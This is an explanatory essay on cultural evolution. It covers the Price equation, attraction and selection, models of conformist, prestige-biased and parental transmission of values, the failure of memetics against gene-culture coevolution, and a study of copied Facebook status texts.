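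Here *z* is the strength of some trait in each member of the older generation, and *w* is the number of learners that person influences, called cultural fitness. A bar means an average, so $\bar{w}$ is the average number of learners per person and $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in the average trait from the older generation to the newer one. The selection term, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the covariance of fitness and trait. It is positive if people with more of the trait have more learners, negative if they have fewer, and zero if there is no such pattern. Without a bar, Δ*z* is the average trait of a person's learners minus that person's own. *E* means the average over the older generation, so the transformation term, *E*(*w*Δ*z*), is the average change in transmission, with each teacher weighted by number of learners.

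Suppose four elders rest for 4, 8, 12 and 16 hours a week, an average of 10. Strict elders are admired, so the one who rests for 4 hours has no pupils, those who rest for 8 and 12 have one each, and the one who rests for 16 has two. Every pupil finds the rule burdensome and rests five hours less than their teacher. The pupils therefore rest for 3, 7, 11 and 11 hours, and the average falls to 8. The selection term is +3, because the average pupil had a teacher who rested for 13 hours, while the average elder rested for 10. The transformation term is −5. The average number of pupils is one, so the equation gives a change of 3 − 5 = −2. If the pupils had cut only three hours, the two terms would have cancelled and the average would have stayed at 10. Someone who looked only at the average would then have thought the custom was being passed down unchanged.

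The equation holds for any set of numbers because it only rewrites the change as a sum, and it can't be used to predict the next generation. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, the behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle (2020) still thinks it is useful, because it shows why biologists can usually infer selection from a steady change and researchers who study culture can't. Cells copy DNA faithfully, and mutations are random with respect to what would be useful, so the transformation term for genes is normally about zero. If a population of fish becomes steadily more streamlined, selection is almost certainly responsible. Human learners have preferences, purposes and poor memories, so the changes they make to what they learn rarely average out to zero.

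### Three ways for songs to become simpler

Nettle illustrated the problem with a simulation of 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Each new singer learned from five singers in the generation before. The trait was the entropy of a person's songs, which measures how hard it is to predict the next note. High-entropy songs have many different jumps in pitch and few repeated phrases, while low-entropy songs are simple and easy to learn. He ran the simulation under three sets of assumptions:

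| Whom learners choose | How learners alter songs | Selection term | Transformation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| More often singers with simple songs | No change on average | Negative | About zero |
| Singers at random | They simplify slightly | About zero | Negative |
| More often virtuosos with complex songs | They simplify considerably | Positive | Negative and larger |

Average complexity fell steadily in all three, and the graphs look almost identical. When learners preferred virtuosos, selection favoured complexity throughout, but the learners forgot so many of the surprising turns that songs still became simpler.

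Likewise, the spread or survival of a value does not show that selection favoured it. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's argument about small families in Italy, for example, works only if daughters' preferences on average match their mothers'. If every woman had a fifth fewer children than her mother, family size would fall from five to about two in four generations, even if women influenced only their own daughters. Historians would have to establish whether Italian women did anything like this, because we can't tell from the falling birth rate alone.

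Even detailed records don't always show whether ideas were copied or rebuilt. Acerbi and Mesoudi describe Olivier Morin's research on portraits, which increasingly showed sitters looking straight at the viewer. Individual painters did not change their style during their careers, but new generations preferred the direct gaze more than their elders had. The historical trend would be the same whether apprentices altered what their teachers showed them or copied mostly from popular pictures that already had a direct gaze.

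Experimenters can separate transformation from selection. In a transmission chain, each participant learns from the previous one and passes the result to the next. Everyone has exactly one learner, so there can be no selection. Jing Xu and colleagues gave volunteers random pairings of made-up words and shades of colour, and over thirteen steps the words came to group the shades much as real languages do. Nettle cites other chains in which grammatical regularity and familiar musical rhythms appeared. He takes these results as evidence that transformation accounts for much of cultural change. That is plausible, but an experiment that excludes selection can't show that selection is weak elsewhere. In another study, people could choose among computer-generated tunes but not alter them, and the music still changed in a consistent direction.

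Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas tested both processes on stories that varied in how disgusting their details were. The disgusting details survived better when people retold the stories, and people favoured the disgusting stories when they could only choose which ones to read and pass on. Acerbi and Mesoudi note that bland material vanished when people were choosing but not when they were retelling, so selection seems to have had the larger effect in this case.

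Nettle also worries that the Price equation requires influence to run one way, from an older set of people to a newer one. This may be roughly right for the sounds of a first language, which children learn early and seldom change. But people argue about morals and politics all their lives and change each other's minds. A populist policy may win people over at first hearing and lose them after a long discussion, so its success depends on how often people discuss it and how often they only hear the slogan. One can try counting statements of a value instead of people, since later statements can't influence earlier ones. But if a statement draws on hundreds of earlier ones, it has so many parents that it has none, a phrase Nettle takes from Godfrey-Smith. In such cases it isn't clear that there is any cultural fitness to measure.

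### How far do the two sides disagree?

Acerbi and Mesoudi work in the tradition of Boyd and Richerson, which usually explains culture by whom and what people choose to copy. They think the dispute is mostly about emphasis. Boyd and Richerson's 1985 models already included *guided variation*, in which people modify what they have learned, for instance by trial and error, and pass on the result. Acerbi and Mesoudi consider this identical to attraction in what they call the narrow sense, meaning transformation as opposed to selection. They object only to the extended sense used by Claidière and colleagues, which treats selection as a special case of attraction. They argue that if attraction covers every non-random change in culture, it is just another name for cultural evolution.

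Whether an idea is copied or rebuilt depends on how closely one looks. People who retell *Cinderella* rarely use the same sentences, but they nearly always keep the girl, the stepmother and the prince, so they pass on the plot accurately but not the wording. Much the same must be true of values. Two generations might both prize honour but disagree about which insults require a duel.

Some practices are also copied more accurately than others. Someone who gets only nine of the ten moves in a Windsor knot right ends up with a tangle, so people have to copy the whole sequence. Acerbi and Mesoudi suggest that the same can be true of dances and rituals. In one experiment, adults opening a transparent box copied even the actions they could see did nothing. They stopped when a fellow participant demonstrated instead of the experimenter, which suggests that people copy more exactly from someone with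 authority. Medieval scribes copied *The Canterbury Tales* so closely that scholars can work out which manuscript came from which. For Acerbi and Mesoudi, accurate copying and reconstruction are the ends of a continuum, and researchers have to find out where each tradition lies.

Sperber and Claidière agree that learning nearly always involves some of both. But they doubt that one can separate choosing an idea from altering it, as Boyd and Richerson's models do. The same limits of memory can make people forget a joke, so that it dies out, or retell it in an easier version, so that it survives. *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution* argues against the comparison with guided variation for a related reason. It argues that the mechanisms that reproduce one legend faithfully can change another drastically, so no general drive to imitate explains why traditions last, and researchers have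 to find out what makes each one attractive. In *Culture without copying or selection*, Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021) later argued that converging alterations alone can produce and maintain culture. Acerbi thus accepts that traditions can exist at the far end of his continuum.

Some disagreement therefore remains about what researchers should assume before they have evidence. Those who start from selection look first at which people and ideas others choose to copy, while those who start from attraction look at what learners add or leave out. Joseph Henrich and Boyd have also used mathematical models to argue that selection can work even when individuals copy badly. One testable difference is that selection needs variety, because people can't favour one version over another if there is only one. If every elder in a village kept sixteen hours of rest, it wouldn't matter which of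 them the young chose as a teacher, but attraction could still change the practice if each learner decided that fifteen was enough.

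## How can values stay stable when each person copies them inaccurately?

In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (2002), the anthropologists Henrich and Boyd accepted for the sake of argument that people copy one another inaccurately and that attractors shape what they learn. Sperber and other critics had inferred from these premises that copying can't keep a tradition going and that selection has little influence on culture. Henrich and Boyd built mathematical models to show that neither conclusion follows.

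### Two strong attractors

Nearly all Illinois farmers who rent land for a share of the crop use one of two contracts. In some communities the farmer and the landowner take half each, and in others the landowner takes two thirds. Contracts vary little within a community, although land quality varies a good deal. Henrich and Boyd suggest that simple ratios are attractors because people find them easier to remember than, say, 1.38 to 3.13. People who come across an odd division tend to mistake it for one of the two familiar ones.

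In their model, each person's idea of a fair contract is a number from 0 (the landowner should get half) to 1 (the landowner should get two thirds). Each learner picks a teacher. In the simulation, the learner then adopts a number halfway between the teacher's number and 0 if the teacher's number is below 0.6, or halfway between it and 1 if it is above. Learners also slightly prefer teachers with high numbers, perhaps because people who favour two thirds do better in business. A learner is 5 per cent more likely to pick a given teacher at 1 than one at 0.

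Attraction works so fast that after five rounds of learning, the distance to the nearer attractor is about 3 per cent of what it was, and nearly everyone holds one of two views. Attraction then has almost nothing left to change, so the slight preference for some teachers decides the outcome. If 40 per cent of people start on the two-thirds side, more than half hold that view after nine rounds and more than 90 per cent after about 54, leaving chance aside. The equation for this slow stage is the one biologists use for competing alleles. Strong attraction here makes ideas behave more like replicators, provided there are at least two attractors, although Sperber's camp had offered it as a reason to abandon the idea of replicators.

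Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, replied that this result depends on treating attraction as deterministic. In Henrich and Boyd's version, nobody whose teacher is on the two-thirds side ever ends up on the other. Claidière and Sperber treat attraction as probabilistic, and argue that attraction and selection then both affect the outcome. A small calculation supports them. Suppose that 2 per cent of the people who learn from a two-thirds teacher settle on equal shares anyway, and that nobody switches the other way. The two-thirds view then levels off at 58 per cent instead of taking over. If 6 per cent switch, it dies out despite its 5 per cent advantage. Weak selection therefore decides the outcome only where people switch between attractors even more rarely than selection moves them.

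### Following the majority

Henrich and Boyd's next model has just two views, A and B, and very poor copying. Suppose that A is the view that a crew should share its catch equally, and B that the boat's owner should take more. A share *q* of the older generation holds A, and each learner picks one older person and misreads that person's view with probability *u*. The share holding A in the next generation is

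$$q' = (1 - 2u)q + u.$$

For genes, the chance of a copying error, *u*, is about one in a million, so the share of a population carrying a variant barely changes. For values, Henrich and Boyd set *u* at 0.2. If 80 per cent of people hold value A, the share falls to 68, 61 and then 56 per cent over three generations, and continues towards half. In a village that began with 20 per cent, the share would rise towards half just as quickly. Under these assumptions the critics are right, because any local tradition is soon lost.

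Now suppose that each learner observes ten people, guesses each one's view with the same 20 per cent error, and adopts whichever view seems more common, choosing at random if there is a tie. When 80 per cent hold A, a learner guesses A for any one person only 68 per cent of the time, but adopts A about 87 per cent of the time. The share holding A therefore rises from 80 per cent to 87, then to 93 and 96, and settles near 97. If everyone starts with A, only about 2 per cent of learners adopt B, even though 20 per cent of guesses are wrong, because adopting B takes at least five wrong guesses out of ten.

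This is a form of *conformist transmission*, a tendency to adopt the most common variant at a rate higher than its share of the population. McElreath and Henrich (2006), in *Modeling Cultural Evolution*, suggest that people may have evolved this tendency partly because it reduces errors in learning.

The rule can also keep neighbouring groups different, because it favours whichever view is already ahead. If 20 per cent of a village hold A, that share falls to about 13 per cent, then 7, and settles near 3. Two villages with the same boats, the same fish and children equally prone to copying errors could therefore keep opposite customs because A started with a majority in one and a minority in the other. Attractors that everyone shares would instead make the villages more alike.

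The rule works only with a fairly large sample. If learners observed only three people, a majority of 80 per cent would fall to 76 per cent and keep falling to half. With five, the majority would settle at about 85 per cent. A child who knows the opinions of only two parents and an aunt can't average out much error.

The model also assumes that people mistake A for B as often as B for A. Suppose instead that equal sharing is harder to grasp, so that learners misread A 30 per cent of the time and B only 10 per cent. The average error is still 20 per cent when the two views are equally common, and learners still follow the majority of ten. But even if everyone begins with A, A's share falls to 90, 81, 71 and 56 per cent over four generations, and B has the majority from the fifth. Conformity is good at removing random errors but much worse at resisting attraction, which is a shared bias. Henrich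 and Boyd have shown that traditions can be stable despite inaccurate copying, but a tradition's content still affects whether it lasts.

Errors can even help selection by supplying the variety it needs. McElreath and Henrich describe a model in which each learner averages what two older people do, such as how many hours they rest. Averaging alone would make everyone the same. But if learners misjudge each person's hours by about three, their mistakes keep adding variety, and the population settles into a stable spread, with people typically three hours from the average.

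Conformity makes it hard for a better practice to spread while it is rare. Suppose learners still observe ten people with 20 per cent error, but successful people attract more attention. If holders of A are twice as successful as holders of B and attract twice the attention, A spreads from almost nothing. If they are only one and a half times as successful, A gets stuck at about 4 per cent of the population unless something else first raises it above roughly a fifth. Henrich and Boyd accept that selection on culture therefore has to be fairly strong, but they think it usually is, since new techniques often spread within decades.

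### Copying people with prestige

Learners often can't tell who is most successful, let alone why. A good hunter may owe his kills to his tracking, his bow or his sleep, and hunting large game is so unpredictable that one season's kills say little about his skill. In 2001 Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed that people therefore look for signs of success, such as the respect and attention that others freely give someone, and then copy much of what that person does. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) reviews the evidence for this *prestige bias*. Copying broadly makes the learner more likely to pick up whatever makes the hunter successful, but the learner may also copy his tattoos or his magic charm.

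A value that does nothing for success can spread in the same way. Suppose that a tenth of the adults in a village are admired hunters, and that 60 per cent of the hunters and 20 per cent of the other adults think it shameful to eat before sunset. Then 24 per cent of all adults hold this value. If half of the children learn from a hunter and half from somebody else, 40 per cent of the next generation will hold it, even though it doesn't help anyone hunt. Whether it then spreads further depends on who becomes a hunter. If hunters mostly train the children who copied them, the value will remain more common among hunters and keep spreading. If hunting talent is distributed at random, hunters will be no more likely than their neighbours to hold the value, and its share will stop growing.

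Prestige can also reinforce itself. Nakata, Masumi and Toya (2024), in *Formalising prestige bias*, distinguish cues that belong to a person, such as a job title or a confident manner, from the attention that person already receives. Learners who rely on attention add to it, so someone who is slightly ahead by luck may become much more influential. Relying on a job title creates no such feedback, and most earlier models fixed each person's prestige for life. Nakata and colleagues also point out that Henrich and Boyd's equations assume that people copy the successful, which differs from copying the prestigious when prestigious people are not the most successful.

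In an experiment by Atkisson and colleagues, participants designed virtual arrowheads and could see how long others had spent looking at each rival design. They copied the designs that had drawn more attention, although the experimenters had made attention unrelated to how well an arrowhead performed. When the experimenters later revealed the scores as well, participants relied on attention about as much as on scores. Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that participants may have got used to the attention cue in the earlier rounds. In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* (Brand, Heap and colleagues, 2020), people in an online task first copied successful players, and others then used the number of times someone had been copied as a guide. This was a sensible short cut because the first copiers had known the scores.

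There is weaker evidence outside the laboratory that people prefer to copy those with prestige. Jiménez and Mesoudi report that ethnographies give this claim little support, though earlier anthropologists may not have looked for such copying. The Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon still respect good hunters, but hunting skill no longer gives a man influence at village meetings, while schooling and fluent Spanish do. Respect for hunters seems to have persisted after it stopped being useful, but it doesn't seem to give them much power to pass on their other opinions.

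Copying the best can also preserve a skill when nearly every copy is worse than the original. In Henrich and Boyd's last model, everyone tries to imitate the most skilled person. A typical learner falls short by an amount *α*, but results scatter by an amount *β*, so a few surpass their teacher through luck or a fortunate mistake, and one of them becomes the next teacher. Average skill rises if the number of learners, *N*, satisfies

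$$N > e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}.$$

If *α* is 4 and *β* is 1, it takes about 31 learners. If *α* doubles and *β* triples, eight or nine are enough, because more learners get lucky when copying is more variable. The model works well for arrows, because people can see which ones fly straight. It is harder to apply to values, because people who disagree about values may also disagree about who is best to imitate. Henrich and Boyd expect no steady improvement where copies are poor and go wrong in similar ways, and they mention some religious beliefs as an example.

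### Parents who pass on their own values

Conformity can keep two villages different from each other, but it nearly eliminates minority values within each. Yet many religious and ethnic minorities have kept their traditions while living among a much larger population. *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) attributes this to the efforts of parents, whom Henrich and Boyd's models leave out.

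In their model, each parent has one child and holds one of two traits. A parent with trait 1 passes it on directly with probability *d*₁, and one with trait 2 does so with probability *d*₂. If that fails, the child adopts the trait of someone picked at random from the whole population. If *q* is the share of parents with trait 1, the share in the next generation is

$$q' = q + q(1 - q)(d_1 - d_2).$$

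Bisin and Verdier assume that parents choose how hard to try to pass on their trait. Parents care about their children but judge the children's lives by their own tastes, which Bisin and Verdier call *imperfect empathy*. A devout mother may want her son to be happy but be unable to see a life without prayer as good. Effort takes time and money, and it makes a difference only if the child would otherwise have picked up the other trait. For a parent with trait 1, the chance of that is 1 − *q*, so parents try less hard the more common their trait is. With a simple cost function, and if both types of parent care equally, *d*₁ is 1 − *q* and *d*₂ is *q*.

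In a population of 100 families, 20 have a minority trait. Minority parents pass their trait directly to 16 of their 20 children. The other 4 copy a random member of the population, so on average 0.8 of them take up the minority trait. Majority parents expect their children to pick up the majority trait from society, so they pass it on directly to only 16 of their 80 children. The other 64 also copy at random, and on average 12.8 of them take up the minority trait. The minority's share grows from 20 to 29.6 per cent in one generation and to about 38 per cent in the next. It settles at half, where both groups try equally hard to pass on their traits.

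By contrast, if each group's effort were fixed, the group that tried harder would eventually take over completely. Selection through family size doesn't protect minorities either. Bisin and Verdier show that if parents choose how many children to have but not how hard to teach them, parents in the majority have more, because they can expect their children to turn out like them. The minority then tends to disappear.

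A lasting mixture can be uneven. In *Economic Models of Identity Formation and Cultural Transmission* (Bisin and Verdier, 2026), a trait's stable share is the strength of its holders' desire for children like themselves, divided by the sum of both groups' desires. A minority can therefore stay at 20 per cent if majority parents care four times as much as minority parents. To stay at 2 per cent, majority parents would have to care 49 times as much, which is hard to believe. The model is therefore better at explaining why a small minority survives than why it stays small. Conversion, emigration and differences in family size might explain why it stays small, but the basic model doesn't include them.

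Parents can also choose their children's company. Bisin and Verdier obtain a lasting mixture of values when parents both teach at home and choose a neighbourhood or school. In *Beyond the Melting Pot*, they argue that members of minorities search harder for a spouse from their own group and spend more on raising their children in its ways. In the model, even when minority and majority parents are equally attached to their traditions, minority parents do more because their children are surrounded by people who live differently.

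The result reverses if parents need help from outside. In a version that Bisin and Verdier call "It takes a village to raise a child", a parent's effort works only if the child also meets a role model with the same trait. Few minority children do, so their parents' effort rarely works and the parents make less of it. With the same starting point and a similar cost function, the minority shrinks from 20 to about 18.5 per cent in one generation and eventually disappears. A religious school or a close-knit neighbourhood may therefore matter more than the strength of parents' convictions, because it supplies role models.

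In both versions some of the parents' effort is wasted. When the two groups are equally large and try equally hard, their efforts cancel out, and the mixture would stay the same if everybody stopped. But no parent has a reason to stop alone. Bisin and Verdier prove that both groups would be better off if each cut its effort by the same amount.

The survival of minorities is only modest evidence for the model, because economists set out to explain that survival in the first place. Bisin and Verdier say in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization* that the resilience of ethnic and religious traits motivated much of the research. A more demanding test is whether parents in the same tradition try harder to pass it on where fewer people share it, and whether their effort affects what their children adopt.

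### How conformist are people?

Henrich and Boyd's model requires conformist transmission, which means that people side with the majority more often than they would by copying someone at random. Random copiers side with a 60 per cent majority 60 per cent of the time, which leaves each side's share unchanged. The classic experiments on conformity showed that people often go along with a majority, but they don't settle whether people do so more often than random copiers would.

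*Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* measures the strength of the tendency with an exponent, *f*. If a share *x* of people have a trait, the chance that a learner adopts it is

$$\frac{x^f}{x^f + (1 - x)^f}.$$

When *f* is 1, the chance is *x*. When *f* is 2, a 60 per cent majority attracts 69 per cent of learners, and when *f* is 1.1 it attracts 61 per cent. Even this weak conformity eventually makes the more common trait universal if there are no errors, but it may achieve very little if there are. With *f* at 1.1 and Henrich and Boyd's 20 per cent error, a majority of 80 per cent falls to about 70, 63 and 58 per cent over three generations, hardly better than the 68, 61 and 56 without any conformity. At that error rate, *f* must be above about 1.67 to preserve a majority. When *f* is 1.1, a majority can last only if the error rate is below about 4.5 per cent.

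Experiments have produced mixed results on how strong the tendency to conform is. In one, visitors could fill in a card with either writing or a drawing, and the experimenters varied how many of the cards on display had writing on them. Visitors were more likely to write when they saw more written cards, but the relation was close to linear, with at most a weak conformist component. The choice had few consequences, and people might follow a majority more closely when neighbours disapprove of dissent. Nakata and colleagues report that people who can see both what is common and what succeeds often prefer to copy what succeeds.

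People can side with the majority far more often than its share predicts without conforming to it. Suppose 70 per cent of villagers have chosen the better of two wells, and a newcomer who tastes the water has a 90 per cent chance of picking the better one. She then has a 90 per cent chance of siding with the majority, even though she hasn't looked at what anyone else did. Likewise, people may agree with most of their neighbours about honesty because the same experiences persuaded them all.

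On present evidence, conformity alone probably could not preserve values if people misread one another as often as Henrich and Boyd suppose. But few experiments have measured how often people do this, and someone who hears a neighbour praise thrift a hundred times may have little doubt about what the neighbour thinks.

### Reasons and arguments

In Bisin and Verdier's basic model, children take on a parent's trait or a stranger's without choosing between them. Bisin and Verdier's 2026 survey describes newer models in which children do choose, for instance between keeping a minority identity and adopting another, and parents foresee that choice. If the benefits of belonging to a group increase with its size, minority parents may have less to offer their children, and the population can lose its mix of traits.

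None of these models explains where a new value comes from. *Five clarifications about cultural evolution* (2013) objects that theories built on biased copying neglect creative thought, in which people form new associations among ideas they already have. In Henrich and Boyd's model, new variants arise only as errors, so thinking up a new moral principle counts the same as mishearing an old one.

The calculations above also leave out argument. A learner copies the majority, a respected person or a parent, but never asks why anyone holds the view. People do ask, and an answer can persuade them to disagree with both the majority and their parents. One could represent this in Henrich and Boyd's majority model by making learners abandon one view more often than the other. If people gave up A three times as often as B because they had heard a good objection to it, A would collapse even if everyone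 had held it at first, just as it did when people found it harder to grasp, because the equation would be the same.

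## Why did memetics fail as a science, and what replaced it?

The models of conformity, prestige and parental effort owe very little to memetics, the attempt to build a science of culture on memes as replicators. Economists built some of them, and most of the others came from *gene-culture coevolution*, a rival research programme that Boyd, Richerson, Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman began in the 1970s to study how genetic and cultural inheritance affect each other. That programme is still growing, whereas the only memetics journal closed in 2005.

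### Popular books and a small journal

Memes became famous through books for general readers. Dennett used the idea in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) and *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). Richard Brodie's *Virus of the Mind* and Aaron Lynch's *Thought Contagion* followed in 1996, and Blackmore's *The Meme Machine* in 1999. Jesiek (2003), in *Betwixt the Popular and Academic*, calls this pattern of growth atypical because the idea spread among the public before it gained much standing in universities.

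The *Journal of Memetics* appeared only online, from 1997 to 2005, and closed for lack of good submissions. *Why Did Memetics Fail?* (Chvaja, 2020) reports that it published 41 original studies and four commemorative ones, or about five articles a year. Web of Science, a large index of academic journals, listed only 41 articles that used the word "memetics" between 1986 and 2004. Even sympathetic authors began to avoid the word. Kate Distin published *The Selfish Meme* in 2005, but her next book, *Cultural Evolution* (2011), used "meme" only in the references and in an appendix explaining why she had given it up.

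### Edmonds's three challenges

In *Three Challenges for the Survival of Memetics* (2002), Bruce Edmonds, one of the journal's editors, warned that the field would become "a minor footnote in the history of science" unless it produced results, and he listed three that would save it.

One of Edmonds's challenges was to produce a conclusive case study of a single cultural process that evolves as genes do. Researchers would have to identify a physical copying mechanism outside the mind, trace long, unbroken lines of accurate copies, and show that the successful variants had some identifiable advantage and that the numbers fitted population genetics. Edmonds mentioned the Price equation, but any data would satisfy it, so a demanding test would need a more specific model. He suggested studying nursery rhymes, which children learn by rote and which survive in printed collections hundreds of years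 old. Legal phrases were another candidate, because lawyers copy them exactly to avoid giving a court anything new to interpret. A study showing that the more memorable rhymes had outlasted the others, through many generations of accurate copying, would have met much of this challenge.

Edmonds also wanted a theory that predicts when it helps to think in terms of memes. Someone who learns that the 192 bus from Stockport goes to central Manchester may tell a friend, but people who need to be sure will check the timetable. The information is useful because it is true, and it rarely passes through a long chain of people. A nursery rhyme may last simply because it is easy to remember. To meet the challenge, a theory would have to use information researchers can obtain to predict which items are like the rhyme and which are like the bus route, and the predictions would have to come true.

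Edmonds's last request was for a computer simulation in which imitation appears without the programmer building it in. The simulated individuals would have to behave believably and start to copy one another, and the copied patterns would have to evolve in ways that did not simply serve the individuals. He compared this to showing how life could emerge from interacting chemicals.

By the journal's final issue, Edmonds had decided that memetics had failed. *Memetics is Dead but What's the Study of Cultural Evolution Otherwise About?* (2015), a blog post, quotes his verdict at length. He thought only the narrow approach, which relies on a close analogy between memes and genes, had failed. The broad approach, which models social life as an evolutionary process, was continuing in other journals under other names. He complained that memeticists had tried to explain religion and consciousness before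 they had any evidence, and that much of their work only redescribed what people already knew. For example, calling a hymn a meme doesn't explain why congregations sing it.

Edmonds also published a graph in which the number of Google Scholar articles mentioning memetics seemed to peak in 2001 and then fall steeply. Tyler repeated the search in November 2008 and found that the number had risen every year from 1990 to 2006. He seems to be right that the graph fell because Google Scholar had not finished indexing the most recent articles when Edmonds made it. *What happened to Memetics?* also counts 4,957 articles from 2005 to 2013 and concludes that the field is alive. But these counts include articles that mention memetics once to dismiss it, and would include Edmonds's own article declaring the field dead. A better measure would be the number of researchers testing hypotheses about memes,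 which neither Tyler nor the later article provides.

### The rival programme

Chvaja compared memetics with gene-culture coevolution to find out why only the latter became established. Gene-culture coevolution began as mathematical models of when an organism benefits from learning from others. Boyd and Richerson said they were not interested in what units of culture are made of. They worked with observable traits, as ecologists do when they study animal behaviour without knowing the genes involved.

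This gave their colleagues things to measure. For instance, if keeping cattle gave an advantage to adults who could digest milk, the gene for this ability should be most common where herding began earliest, and Chvaja reports that it is. In laboratory experiments, people copied whoever was most successful when they could see the results, and copied the most common choice when everyone did equally well.

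In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson also used fieldwork records from New Guinea to test *cultural group selection*, the idea that a custom can spread because groups that have it outlast or absorb groups that don't. They estimated from the rate at which groups had died out that the process takes 500 to 1,000 years. Chvaja counts this as support for the idea. The estimate also limits what the idea can explain, since a custom that spreads through a country in fifty years must have spread in some other way.

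The programme also acquired institutions. Henrich built on Boyd and Richerson's work and Michael Muthukrishna on Henrich's, while the students of leading memeticists rarely continued their teachers' work. Researchers set up shared databases of the world's religions and, as Templeton Ideas reports, founded a society for cultural evolution in 2016. Stockholm University has a Centre for Cultural Evolution. In *A bibliometric analysis of the interdisciplinary field of cultural evolution*, Youngblood and Lahti mapped co-authorship and found that output and collaboration were both increasing, although their map covers more than gene-culture coevolution. Muthukrishna and Henrich now recommend the theory to psychologists, arguing that many findings in psychology fail to replicate partly because researchers have no general theory on which to base predictions.

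Memeticists disagreed about what memes are. Juan Delius thought they were meanings stored in the connections between brain cells, and Aunger thought they were the cells' tendencies to fire. William Benzon put them outside the head, in pots, knives and written words. Lynch held that a person's memory of an earthquake is a meme if it comes from the evening news, but not if it comes from feeling the ground shake.

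Chvaja traces these arguments to Dawkins's book. Dawkins had taken from Williams the view that selection needs replicators, so his followers thought they had to find the replicator first. Biologists had worked in the opposite order. Mendel studied inheritance in peas in the nineteenth century, but Watson and Crick didn't describe the structure of DNA until 1953. Dawkins's followers also stressed that memes can spread without helping people to survive or reproduce. Chvaja thinks this emphasis left them without the predictions that come from asking what a practice does for people in a particular environment.

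In her 2024 encyclopedia article, Blackmore replies that it was mostly the critics who worried about units, since memeticists treat a meme as whatever information people copy. This is true of her own work, but Delius, Aunger, Lynch and Benzon all tried to say what and where memes are. A stronger objection to Chvaja is that he may have cause and effect backwards, because people with no data to discuss are likely to argue about definitions. With only two programmes to compare, it is hard to tell. Chvaja mentions other possible causes, such as the habit of publishing in popular books without peer review. He also measures a theory's success by how many scientists use it, which he says can't show whether the theory is any good.

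### What did memetics predict?

Blackmore (2010), in *Memetics does provide a useful way of understanding cultural evolution*, predicts that if memes drove the growth of the human brain, the parts that grew most should be the ones people use to imitate. She says that brain scans have confirmed this. As with Higgs's computer model, though, imitation that was simply useful to genes would explain the result equally well. She also predicted that any system able to imitate sounds and follow another's gaze would develop a language, even if it gained nothing from having one. Simple robots have done so, which shows that language can arise without being useful, but not that human language did. The robots wouldn't meet Edmonds's last challenge either, because their designers built them to imitate.

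Another of her tests concerned the problem of circularity, which the biologist David Sloan Wilson had illustrated with the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. Blackmore, Larry Bull and Nick Rose tried to measure that tune's appeal separately from its popularity. They let children aged four to eight press keys to play the first four notes of the Fifth or of three other symphonies, and expected them to choose the Fifth most often. The experiment failed because every child old enough to do the task already knew the music. The method was sound, and someone could repeat it with tunes that no child has heard. In 2010 Blackmore thought it was still too early to judge how well memetics' predictions would do.

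The two programmes are hard to tell apart by their predictions. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a 2000 collection of essays on memes, Aunger argued that good indirect evidence for memes would be a direction in cultural change that people's own goals can't explain. Tools such as the compass improved over many generations, perhaps because people kept choosing the best ones, or perhaps because the designs that got copied were those that had become more useful to people. Compasses would get better in either case, so their improvement isn't evidence for one account over the other.

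Gene-culture coevolution allows even for values that harm their holders' reproduction, as in Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's model of small families in Italy. In 2019 Blackmore asked on her website whether memetics and gene-culture coevolution were the same theory, and wrote that if so "I might as well give up on memetics!" By 2024 she had concluded that they differ over the ultimate beneficiary of culture, which is the meme in memetics and the gene in gene-culture coevolution. If Godfrey-Smith is right that there is no deeper fact about who benefits, no observation could show which theory is right on that point.

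Linquist (2016), in *Which evolutionary model best explains the culture of honour?*, tried to derive conflicting predictions from the rival models. In a culture of honour, people respond aggressively to insults and threats. Using records of traditional societies around the world, Linquist found that this kind of aggression was more common among herders than among crop farmers. Chvaja, drawing on this work, argues that if memes spread regardless of what they do for people, practices should not vary with the way people make a living. On that reading, the result counts against memetics. A memeticist could answer that herders have more reason to remember and repeat stories about revenge, but a similar answer could be given whatever the records showed. Linquist favoured *cultural niche construction* over both memetics and gene-culture coevolution. In this model, people change their surroundings,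 which then shape how later generations behave.

### Copying text online

In the lecture *Why is there still no science of memes?*, Blackmore (2005) wondered whether memetics was going on under other names. To some extent it is, since many researchers still ask what gets an idea copied. In *Finding a Niche for Memetics in the 21st Century*, Gatherer (2005) expected the field to survive by testing models of culture against data. The clearest results since then come from text that people copy and alter online.

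*Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014) followed Facebook status updates from April 2009 to October 2011. Status updates had no "Share" button at the time, so users had to copy and paste texts they liked, and could change them as they did so. The researchers traced 4,087 texts, which had over 460 million copies in all. One of these texts was the health-care slogan that conservatives rewrote, and one early wording of it had more than 470,000 exact copies.

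Adamic and colleagues compared their data with the *Yule process*, which biologists have used to explain why some groups of species are so much larger than others. In this model, every existing copy is equally likely to be copied next, and a fixed share of new copies contain a change. If changes are rare, about ten times as many versions should reach 100 copies as reach 1,000. Nearly all of the 123 texts with the most versions came close to this pattern. In the model, no version is better than any other, so the popular ones are those that appeared early or were lucky. The researchers acknowledge that other processes can produce the same pattern, but the match shows that popularity alone is poor evidence of appeal.

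Some wordings seemed to help. Versions that included "paste if you agree" had on average 2.8 times as many copies as versions of the same text without it. Another common formula was the claim that most readers wouldn't copy the text but a few admirable people would. Versions with this dare averaged about 11 copies, against 7 for versions in general. In 102 of the 144 texts where it appeared, the person who added it had already used it in another text or had a friend who had. So the formula was probably passing from one text to another, much as genes for antibiotic resistance pass between bacteria.

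This comes close to the case study Edmonds had asked for. The copying was physical and mostly accurate, the researchers could trace who had copied whom, and the numbers fitted a model from biology. The evidence that phrases such as "paste if you agree" helped a text spread is weaker, because people who add them may also have more friends, or friends who are more willing to copy things. The texts also did not settle on a best version over time. The study would be difficult to repeat, since users can now share an exact copy with one click, as *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) points out.

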